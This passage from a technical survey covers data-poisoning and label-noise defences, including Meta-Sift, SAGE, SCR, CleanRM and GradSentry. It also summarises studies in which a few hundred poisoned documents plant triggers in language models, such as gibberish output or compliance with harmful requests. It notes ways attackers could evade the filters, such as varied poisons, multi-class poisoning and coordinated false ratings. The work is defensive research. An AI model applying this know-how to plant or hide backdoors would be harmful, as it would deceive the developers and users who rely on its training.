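| Frequency detector, poison found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD, AUROC for spotting backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU, attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, accuracy with 20% wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that poisoning less than 1% of the verified set can make a defence fail. I-BAU is direct evidence of this, since it failed with 0.8% poisoned. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%. MW-Net is much less sensitive. With a fifth of its verified set mislabelled, it was still more accurate than training without a defence, which reached 70.0%.

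They also measured how well people can verify samples. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 10% poison from a different attack. Three inspectors checked each set. The inspectors missed 8% of poisons with only a changed label, 11% of those with both a changed label and a changed picture, and over 86% of those with only a changed picture. They also flagged 9% of the clean pictures, so they did little better than guessing when only the picture had changed.

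At these rates, inspection hardly cleans the data. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures were poisoned, inspectors would accept about 86 of them along with 819 of the 900 clean ones, reducing the share of poison only from 10% to 9.5%. If 1% of the original data were poisoned, a verified set of 100 accepted pictures would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one poisoned picture. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, though, and inspectors might do better with larger ones.

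### Choosing a clean subset automatically

Meta-Sift, proposed by Zeng and colleagues, builds the verified set without human inspection. It assumes that poisoned samples are a minority and follow a different distribution from clean ones, so a model trained on clean samples should have a high loss on poisoned ones. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the split of the data in which training on one part gives the highest loss on the other.

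Trying every way of dividing the data is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. A small network computes the weight from the sample's loss. For each batch, Meta-Sift makes a trial update of the main model using the current weights. It then adjusts the small network to increase the updated model's loss on low-weight samples. Then it updates the main model with the new weights. After one pass through the data, it scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each picture. It repeats the procedure several times, averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted pictures in each class.

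On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in about 500 seconds, and none was poisoned in any of twelve attacks. The frequency detector found 88.5% of BadNets poisons with this set, 89.3% with a truly clean set, and 44.9% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

Meta-Sift's precision falls as it selects a larger set. On a dataset of traffic signs, precision remained high up to about 4,000 pictures, or 10% of the data, under a label-flipping attack, but only up to about 2,000 under Narcissus. The method is therefore better suited to a defence that needs a small reference set than to one that has to find every poison.

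### Learning from confirmed poisons

SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses a verified set that includes known poisons. By default, the set contains 22 samples from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons.

A classifier trained on 22 samples would overfit, so SAGE doesn't fit any parameters to them. It first trains an encoder on CIFAR-100 to place pictures of the same class close together. It then freezes the encoder and scores each suspect sample by its similarity to the verified ones:

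ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sim(i, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified sample j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how much the nearest samples dominate. SAGE removes the sample if ĝ is at least 0.5.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean samples of its own class and 0.2 to the other 18. Its score is 0.93 with τ = 13, so SAGE removes it, but only 0.44 with τ = 3.5, so SAGE keeps it. Han and colleagues list learned values close to both in different tests of the encoder, so τ could matter a great deal.

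They compared SAGE with Deep k-NN and EPIC on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. The table gives the averages for ε = 16.

| Attack and defence | Poisons found | Pictures removed | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, none | | 0 | 25 |
| Feature collision, Deep k-NN | 85 | 273 | 10 |
| Feature collision, EPIC | 454 | 9,190 | 0 |
| Feature collision, SAGE | 497 | 769 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope, none | | 0 | 100 |
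| Bullseye polytope, Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope, EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 15 |
| Bullseye polytope, SAGE | 496 | 832 | 0 |
| Gradient matching, none | | 0 | 95 |
| Gradient matching, Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10 |
| Gradient matching, EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5 |
| Gradient matching, SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5 |

Across all three values of ε tested, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and kept attack success at or below 5%. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the data, and 35% to 51% of the removed pictures were clean.

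Deep k-NN found far fewer feature collision poisons here than in the tests by Peri and colleagues. One likely reason is the strict limit on pixel changes. If a poison can't reach the target's class in feature space, its neighbors are less likely to outvote its label, but it is also less harmful. Without a defense, the attack succeeded only a quarter of the time.

EPIC removed 20,174 pictures but only 60 of the gradient matching poisons, whereas removing that many pictures at random would remove about 200. Those 60 could still have included the few effective poisons, but Han and colleagues didn't check. Differences in training may also explain part of the drop in attack success. After Deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 pictures, clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, which is far too much for so small a loss of data. The gradient matching figures are therefore weaker evidence for all three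 defences than they appear.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and lowered attack success from 30% to 10%. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, it lowered attack success from 91% to 13%. Activation clustering lowered it to 4%, but with lower clean accuracy than SAGE. Against three versions of Wicked Oddities, SAGE left attack success between 27% and 46%. Only one defence, FLARE, did better on these, and it reduced clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%.

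Obtaining the verified set takes more work than its size suggests. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a defender has to examine about 200 random pictures to find two poisons, and recognise them, which professional inspectors mostly failed to do. Han and colleagues assume a slower forensic examination. They didn't test what happens if one of the 20 supposedly clean samples is poisoned. SAGE also assumes that the other poisons resemble the confirmed ones, so an attacker could try to evade it by making poisons more varied.

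### Removing what clean samples can explain

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs only clean verified samples, but it needs more of them, with 30 per class or 300 in total for CIFAR-10. It trains a network on the suspect data and uses the network's features. For each suspect sample, it finds the weighted average of the features of verified samples in the same class that is closest to the suspect sample's features. It then subtracts this average from the suspect sample's features to get a residual.

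Suppose the verified deer have features between (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and a trigger adds 2 to the third number. A triggered deer at (3, 1, 2) is 2.4 from the class average of (2, 2, 0), while a clean but unusual deer at (4, 0, 0) is 2.8 away. A detector that uses distance from the average would flag the clean one first. SCR can reconstruct the clean deer exactly, so its residual is zero. The triggered deer, like every other deer with the trigger, has a residual of (0, 0, 2).

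A residual can also be large because the verified samples don't cover some clean pictures, so SCR looks for a shift that many samples share:

1. In each class, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the residuals. One is centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u.
2. It treats a class as suspect if its shift is much larger than the shifts of most other classes.
3. In a suspect class, it measures how far each residual extends in the direction of u and flags samples above a threshold set from the verified samples.

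On CIFAR-10, SCR found 99.7% of the poisoned samples on average over twelve attacks, four of them clean-label, and flagged 2.0% of the clean samples. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it found over 99.8% and flagged less than 0.5%, but only one of the nine attacks tested there was clean-label. After retraining, average attack success was below 1% on all three datasets. SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned data.

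The overall false positive rate understates the rate for the class under attack. If SCR flags only the target class, all the false positives come from that class, and for the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 they would make up 14% to 27% of its clean pictures. After retraining, accuracy on the target class averaged 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned samples.

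Without its class check, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean samples. The check compares classes, so it assumes that the attacker has only one target class. An attacker who poisoned most classes could raise the typical shift until no class stood out. SCR also needs many samples that share a shift, which a backdoor trigger tends to produce. A handful of bullseye polytope poisons placed on different sides of a target may not share one. Yang and colleagues did not test triggerless attacks or Narcissus.

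## Noisy and poisoned data in language model training

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of questions with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Accidental errors and poison can enter at each stage, and the label may be a text, a rating or a reward instead of one of K classes.

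### What changes when the label is a text

If the recorded answer to a question x has T tokens, its loss is the sum of the losses on the tokens:

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When the loss is summed over tokens, long answers tend to have a higher loss than short ones, whether or not they are right. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect but also reduces the effect of an error in only a few tokens. Suppose a 20-token answer contains one wrong name. The model gives the name a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.9, so the average loss is 0.33. A correct answer in unusual wording, with a probability of 0.7 for each token, has an average loss of 0.36. The small-loss rule would rank the wrong answer as more likely to be clean.

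In pretraining, the model often sees a document only once, so it has no later epochs in which to memorise a wrong label. There are also no repeated measurements for computing scores that track a sample through training, such as AUM. The advantage is that the loss on a new document always comes from a model that hasn't trained on it, as with the held-out predictions in confident learning.

A pretrained model has also learned some of the answers before fine-tuning starts. If it already gives "Paris" a high probability as the capital of France, a training sample with the answer "Lyon" has a high loss from the first step. This doesn't help with facts the model never learned, and where the model is wrong, correct samples have a high loss and look like errors.

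### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of three kinds of error in fine-tuning data on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative, find the answer to a question in a passage, and translate English into French. Label noise meant flipping the sentiment label, or replacing the answer or translation with one from another sample. The other two kinds, typing errors in about 10% of the words and grammatical errors in about 15%, changed only the input.

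The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for questions and BLEU for translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and the percentages in the headings are the share of training samples that were corrupted.

| Task | Model | Clean data | Wrong labels, 20% | Wrong labels, 40% | Typing errors, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
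| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
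| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels did by far the most damage, and input errors did almost none. With 40% of the labels wrong, Qwen2 lost 37 points on sentiment but only 2 on translation. One likely reason is that a flipped sentiment label always gives the same wrong class, whereas wrong translations share no pattern for the model to learn. This can't fully explain the difference, because wrong answers to questions also vary, and Qwen2 lost 18 points on question answering.

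Individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. When 30% of the labels were wrong, Llama-2 scored 95.1 on sentiment, better than with clean data, and 52.2 on questions, far worse than when 40% were wrong.

The study also found that the models' internal features after clean and noisy training differed most in the later layers, which held most of the information about the task. Features from the early layers would be less distorted, but they hold too little task information to replace a frozen encoder in a neighbour check.

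### Noisy ratings and reward models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually first build a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, so errors that the reward model learns from bad ratings pass into the language model.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool based on confident learning, to five public sets of ratings. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the samples in three of them, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. These shares aren't error rates, because random guesses would disagree with half of all two-way ratings even if every rating were correct. The 47.8% may therefore mean only that Cleanlab's model could hardly predict the ratings in SHP.

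Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of matching one set of points to another. It matches recorded ratings rᵢ to the reward model's predictions r̂ⱼ, and each match costs

Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

where z are the responses' features from a frozen encoder. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar and the rating agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rating. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them, and the reward model trains on those matches alone.

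Suppose responses A and B are nearly identical and the model predicts 0.9 for both, but the recorded ratings are 1 for A and 0 for B. Response C is very different, with a prediction of 0.1 and a rating of 0. With squared error as ℓ, matching the ratings of A and C to their own predictions has a cost of 0.01 each. Matching B's rating to its own prediction has a cost of 0.81, and matching it to C's prediction has a higher cost because the two responses are far apart. With κ = 2/3, the lowest-cost plan leaves B out.

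The best κ was close to one minus the noise rate, so SelectiveRM, like Co-teaching, requires a rough estimate of the fraction of ratings that are wrong. Pan and colleagues flipped ratings in three of the cleaner datasets and measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the predictions explain. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.09 for plain training, 0.12 for Co-teaching, 0.26 for Robust DivideMix and 0.31 for SelectiveRM. Without the feature distance in the cost, SelectiveRM still reached 0.28, so most of its gain came from leaving out ratings that disagreed with the predictions.

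Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, keep every rating and correct the loss instead. Their method needs a verified set, for which they reserved 5% of the training data. Each rating says whether a single response is good or bad, so the method doesn't cover comparisons between two responses. A small network estimates two error rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad rating, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one gets a good rating. From a recorded rating r of 0 or 1, CleanRM computes

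r̂* = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a good rating becomes 1.17 and a bad one −0.5. Neither is a possible rating, but a good response gets a good rating 90% of the time, so its corrected rating averages to the correct value, 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. CleanRM trains the small network to make the corrected ratings, taken together with the responses' features, match the verified set as closely as possible under optimal transport.

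The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. For a recorded good rating it is

ℓ̃(1) = [(1 − ν) ℓ(1) − μ ℓ(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)

where ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the ordinary losses for a good and a bad rating. The formula for a recorded bad rating swaps the roles of the two ratings. If the error rates are right, the expected loss equals the loss on the true ratings.

Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with 20 other methods. The table gives R² for some of them. TrainRef, which also uses a verified set, performed best of the 20.

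| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using a separate error rate for each response matters most. With one rate for all responses, CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer dropped from 0.34 to 0.10. The test favors CleanRM, though, because the simulated errors also came from a model that gave each response its own chance of a wrong rating. The researchers also used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.67 with plain reward training, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

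Neither method handles coordinated false ratings well. SelectiveRM relies on correct ratings agreeing with the ratings of similar responses, and its paper warns that adversarial errors could imitate that agreement. CleanRM requires μ + ν to be below one. If an attacker gives a bad rating to every good response of some kind, μ equals one for that kind, and no correction of this form can recover the true ratings.

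### Wrong answers used as rewards

For mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a check of the final answer. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common training method, turns the rewards r into advantages:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong recorded answer does direct harm only if the model sometimes produces it. If the model never produces it, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call such a label inactive.

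Suppose the right answer is 12 but the recorded one is 15. Out of eight attempts, six give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 18. With this active wrong label, the attempt that gives 15 has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven, including all six correct ones, have −0.38.

Early learning survives in this setting. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, half with active wrong labels, and took the most common answer to each problem as the model's prediction. At first its accuracy rose almost equally on problems with right and wrong labels, to over 60%. Later the wrongly labelled problems fell behind. As with images, what the model learns from correctly labelled problems also helps with the others. Their theorem says that this continues while the share of wrong labels is below

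ρ꜀ = γG꜀ / (γG꜀ + Gₙ)

where γ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled problem helps on a wrongly labelled one, and G꜀ and Gₙ are the average sizes of the advantages in the two groups. If the sizes are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The theorem also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the recorded wrong one.

Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses this phase to replace doubtful labels. After about five epochs, it adopts the model's most common answer as the label if two conditions hold:

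- The share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising by more than a set amount per epoch.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has led most often in earlier epochs.

A share that goes from 3 in 8 to 4, 5 and then 6 in 8 rises by 0.125 per epoch, well above the best threshold of 0.05. More than 90% of the most common answers that passed both tests were right. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training with half the labels wrong. Before this training, the model scored 24.8.

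| Method | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1 | 36.6 |
| Random selection | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Online Label Refinement | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Under active noise, small-loss selection left the model worse than it was before training. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that the model's attempts at a problem were all correct or all incorrect, so it learns little from that problem. The small-loss rule therefore selects the least useful samples.

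Labels still have some value even when half are wrong. TTRL, which ignores the recorded answers and always rewards the model's most common answer, scored 36.9 in mathematics, five points below Online Label Refinement under active noise. But TTRL scored higher on three tests outside mathematics, 57.7 against 53.9. With 90% active wrong labels, refinement raised the mathematics score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the model's score before training.

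### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the pretraining data. Researchers used to describe attacks by that share, which implied that an attacker would have to plant a very large number of web pages to poison a large model.

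They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, usually on 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

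The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, with either 1,000 or 100,000 clean samples. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate test with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

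In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) mixed increasing shares of random corruption into pretraining data and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Unlike an attacker who wants a backdoor, one who wants to make the model worse overall therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows.

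A fixed number of poisoned documents is a problem for any method that needs a visible second group, because their share shrinks as the training set grows. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set has about 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones make up roughly one in a million. A mixture model would use its second curve for unusual but harmless text, such as tables or computer code. By the same arithmetic as for rare label errors, the likelihood ratio needed to call a document poisoned would be about a million. The theorem behind spectral signatures would require the poisoned and clean averages to be about 2,400 standard deviations apart.

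The defender can still rank the documents and delete a fixed share. Deleting the most suspect 1% removes 2.6 million documents, a loss that probably matters little in pretraining, so low precision is less of a problem than it is for a small image dataset. As with FLIP, the result depends on how many poisoned samples remain. If fewer than 100 remaining poisoned documents do no harm, the defender needs to remove more than 150 of 250, but more than 900 if the attacker publishes 1,000.

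Whether a score can pick out poisoned documents depends on the planted behaviour. Gibberish should be easy to find by its loss, because tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 have an average loss of at least ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2, far above that of ordinary prose. A document that switches to fluent German after the trigger is unusually hard to predict only at the switch, so its average loss may be close to that of normal text.

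### A shallow model that absorbs the trigger

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed Denoised Product-of-Experts, which applies label-noise methods to backdoors in text classifiers. It treats a poisoned sample as having two problems, a trigger that the model should not learn and a wrong label that it should not fit.

For the trigger, they train two models together. The shallow model consists of only the first few layers of a language model, and the main model is complete. If b and p are their predicted probabilities, the training loss uses the combination

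p̂ = softmax(ln p + β ln b)

where β sets the influence of the shallow model. Suppose a negative review with a trigger has the label "positive", and the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99. If the main model gives it 0.5 and β is 1, the combined probability is 0.99. The gradient that would push the main model towards "positive" is then 0.01 instead of 0.5, so the main model hardly learns the trigger. After training, the defender discards the shallow model.

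Liu and colleagues tried four additions to deal with the wrong labels. R-Drop trains the model to make consistent predictions when parts of the network are switched off at random. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes. Reweighting reduces the influence of samples on which the shallow model is confident. The fourth addition is symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that DBD also uses. The table gives attack success rates in percent on SST-2, a set of film reviews. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, or a mixture of types.

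| Training | Words | Sentence | Structure | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Shallow model only | 10.0 | 18.2 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| With R-Drop | 6.1 | 12.6 | 23.0 | 12.7 |
| With label smoothing | 10.0 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| With reweighting | 7.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| With symmetric cross-entropy | 10.1 | 25.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 |
| Trained on clean data | 11.2 | 21.9 | 25.2 | 20.6 |

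The shallow model accounts for most of the reduction, bringing the rates close to those of a classifier trained without poison. R-Drop and reweighting lower them further in every column, but symmetric cross-entropy slightly raises three of the four. Clean accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 91.6%, compared with 91.2% for training on clean data. The approach depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the task, so the slow triggers and cover samples that defeat ABL on images could also weaken it.

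### Spectral entropy in GradSentry

Denoised Product-of-Experts needs a fixed list of classes, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter fine-tuning data for such models by looking at the shape of each sample's gradient. Before training, they compute the gradient for the output layer, the matrix that converts the model's internal features into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

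G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

At position t, hₜ is the feature vector, pₜ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and eₜ is a vector with 1 for the recorded token and 0 elsewhere. Each token therefore contributes one pattern of changes, and G is the sum of these patterns. To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of G's rows and columns.

Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength σ. GradSentry takes the 16 largest strengths, divides them by their sum to get shares qⱼ, and computes the normalised spectral entropy:

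H = −Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ / ln 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four directions and ln 4 in place of ln 16, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. H measures the variety within one sample's gradient, whereas the effective rank used by Bathula and Joshi measures how much gradients differ between samples.

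Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned samples have higher entropy than clean ones. They argue that training on a clean sample mostly strengthens directions the model already uses for the task, while training on a poisoned one has to preserve the normal answer and also link the trigger to a new output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of entropies across the whole dataset and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest 0 and 1. If it doesn't find two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. Setting the preferred threshold therefore requires a second group in the data, even though computing the score does not. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 to 0.80 for Pythia, another language model.

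The main tests used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-and-answer datasets with 10% of the samples poisoned. The four triggers were odd words, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical style of writing. Each trigger was meant to make the model add an invitation to click a malicious link. The table compares GradSentry with GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. All figures are percentages, and the ranges cover the four triggers.

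| Dataset | Poison found, GradSentry | Poison found, GraCeFul | F1, GradSentry | Clean data kept if nothing is poisoned, GradSentry | Same, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100 | 89–90 | 70–73 | 89.4 | 52.5 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 | 100 | 99.8–99.9 | 99.9 | 95.7 |
| CoQA | 100 | 99–100 | 99.6–99.7 | 99.9 | 77.6 |
| NQ | 100 | 98–100 | 97.4–97.7 | 99.4 | 91.7 |

GradSentry found every poisoned sample and lowered the attack success rate to zero in all 16 tests. With no poison in the data, it kept 97.2% of the samples on average, compared with 79.4% for GraCeFul. GradSentry performed worst on WebQA, where an F1 of about 71% with full recall means a precision of 55%, so nearly half of the removed samples were clean. GraCeFul missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned samples in WebQA, but the attack success rate still fell to zero, so finding the remaining tenth would not have lowered it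 further.

Recall stayed at 100% as the poisoned share varied from 1% to 90%, whereas clustering fails at both ends of that range. The method also worked when all of the model's weights were trainable. Scoring a sample took 20 to 50 milliseconds. The choice of layer matters a great deal. With the automatic threshold, gradients from LoRA, a small set of added weights that many people train instead of the whole model, gave an F1 of at most 27%.

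None of the filters in this comparison ranks samples by their loss. A plain loss filter might also do well before fine-tuning, because the unexpected link would probably give the poisoned answers a high loss. After the model had trained on the same link a few hundred times, their loss would be low.

The length of the answer is a simpler explanation for the high entropy than the one the researchers give. Each token adds at most one direction, so if the loss covers only the answer, a three-token answer has at most three non-zero strengths, and its entropy can't exceed ln 3 / ln 16 ≈ 0.40. Adding a sentence with a link raises this limit because it adds many more tokens. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another might not raise the entropy at all.

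Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an adaptive attacker who knows the method. The attacker pads the question with harmless sentences and places 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text, to make the gradient look more normal. GradSentry still found every poisoned sample in all four datasets. But the attacker kept the same long invitation to click the link, so the test doesn't show what happens when the planted output is a single word.

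## What can be proved about random and malicious corruption

Theorists have studied learning from corrupted data since the 1980s, mostly for two-class problems, using a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner is given labelled samples and picks a rule from a set of candidates, one of which is exactly right. For any distribution of inputs, the chosen rule must, with high probability, misclassify less than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.

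### Four models of corruption

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the main noise models. Random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, flips each label with probability η, independently of everything else. In malicious classification noise, an attacker decides whether to change the label of each randomly picked sample. In malicious noise, whose limits Kearns and Li worked out in 1993, the attacker can replace both the input and the label of each randomly picked sample. In nasty noise, the attacker sees the entire clean dataset and chooses which samples to replace.

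The table shows how low the corruption rate must be if the learner is to guarantee an error below 5%.

| Model | Who picks the samples | What can change | Rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Label | 50% |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Label | 50% |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Input and label | 4.8% |
| Nasty noise | Attacker | Input and label | 2.5% |

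The last two limits follow from the lowest errors a learner can guarantee. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives these errors as η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for nasty noise. They apply to learners that output a fixed rule, but a rule that makes some random choices can have a lower error.

### Why random flips do limited harm

Suppose a rule misclassifies a share r of inputs. It disagrees with a randomly flipped label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so its rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is

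η + (1 − 2η) r

With 40% of labels flipped, the right rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 41%. Noise shrinks the gap between rules but never changes their order, so with enough data the learner can simply choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. A sufficient number of samples is

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε² (1 − 2η)²]

where H is the number of candidate rules and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 candidates and both ε and δ at 5%, this is about 23,500 samples at 20% noise, 212,000 at 40% and 21 million at 49%. To use the formula, the learner needs an upper limit on η. It can estimate η from the data, because the best rule's rate of disagreement approaches the noise rate.

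Letting an attacker decide which of the randomly picked labels to flip doesn't make the problem harder. The result is the same as if chance flipped all the picked labels and the attacker then restored some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement between the right rule and the data, and at most one for any wrong rule, so the right rule still has the fewest disagreements.

The guarantee is of little use for training a large neural network. A network that can fit any labels can match every recorded one, so minimising disagreements with them means memorising every error. Label-noise methods avoid this by relying on early learning, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

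### Why malicious corruption has a lower limit

Suppose 95% of pictures show ordinary trucks and 5% show one particular pickup. Two candidate rules both label the ordinary trucks "truck", but one labels the pickup "truck" and the other labels it "automobile". The attacker can replace one sample in 21 and always inserts the pickup with the wrong label.

The attacker replaces about 100 of the 2,100 samples. The remaining 2,000 contain about 1,900 ordinary trucks and 100 pickups with the right label. The learner therefore sees 100 pickups labelled "truck" and 100 labelled "automobile", whichever rule is right. The labels conflict, but the learner has no way to determine which half to delete. If it chooses the wrong rule, its error is 5%, and more data of the same kind would not help.

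The two labels balance when (1 − η)ε = η, so the limit is η = ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 5%, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip can cause similar damage by changing labels alone. In an example from Diochnos, each candidate rule has to give the same label to all inputs in a group. An attacker picks groups that together hold just over 5% of the inputs and flips slightly more than half the labels in each. The rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is then wrong on all of those groups, although the attacker has changed little more than 2.5% of the labels. BadLabel reverses local majorities in the same way in a neural network.

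These limits describe the worst case over all distributions of inputs, so 4.8% poison doesn't necessarily cause a 5% error on real pictures. They also apply only to errors on ordinary inputs. Pictures with a trigger rarely occur by chance, so a rule can satisfy the PAC standard and still misclassify all of them. The FLIP attack, for example, lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

Blanc and colleagues studied how much an attacker gains by choosing which samples to corrupt when the learner's computing time is limited. If the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, the gain is small, because any efficient method for malicious noise can be converted into one that handles nasty noise at the same rate, though with a larger error. If the learner only has to work for a single known distribution, the gain can be very large. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy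 to compute but hard to reverse, which much of cryptography relies on), an efficient algorithm can learn some problems under malicious noise that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of the rate.

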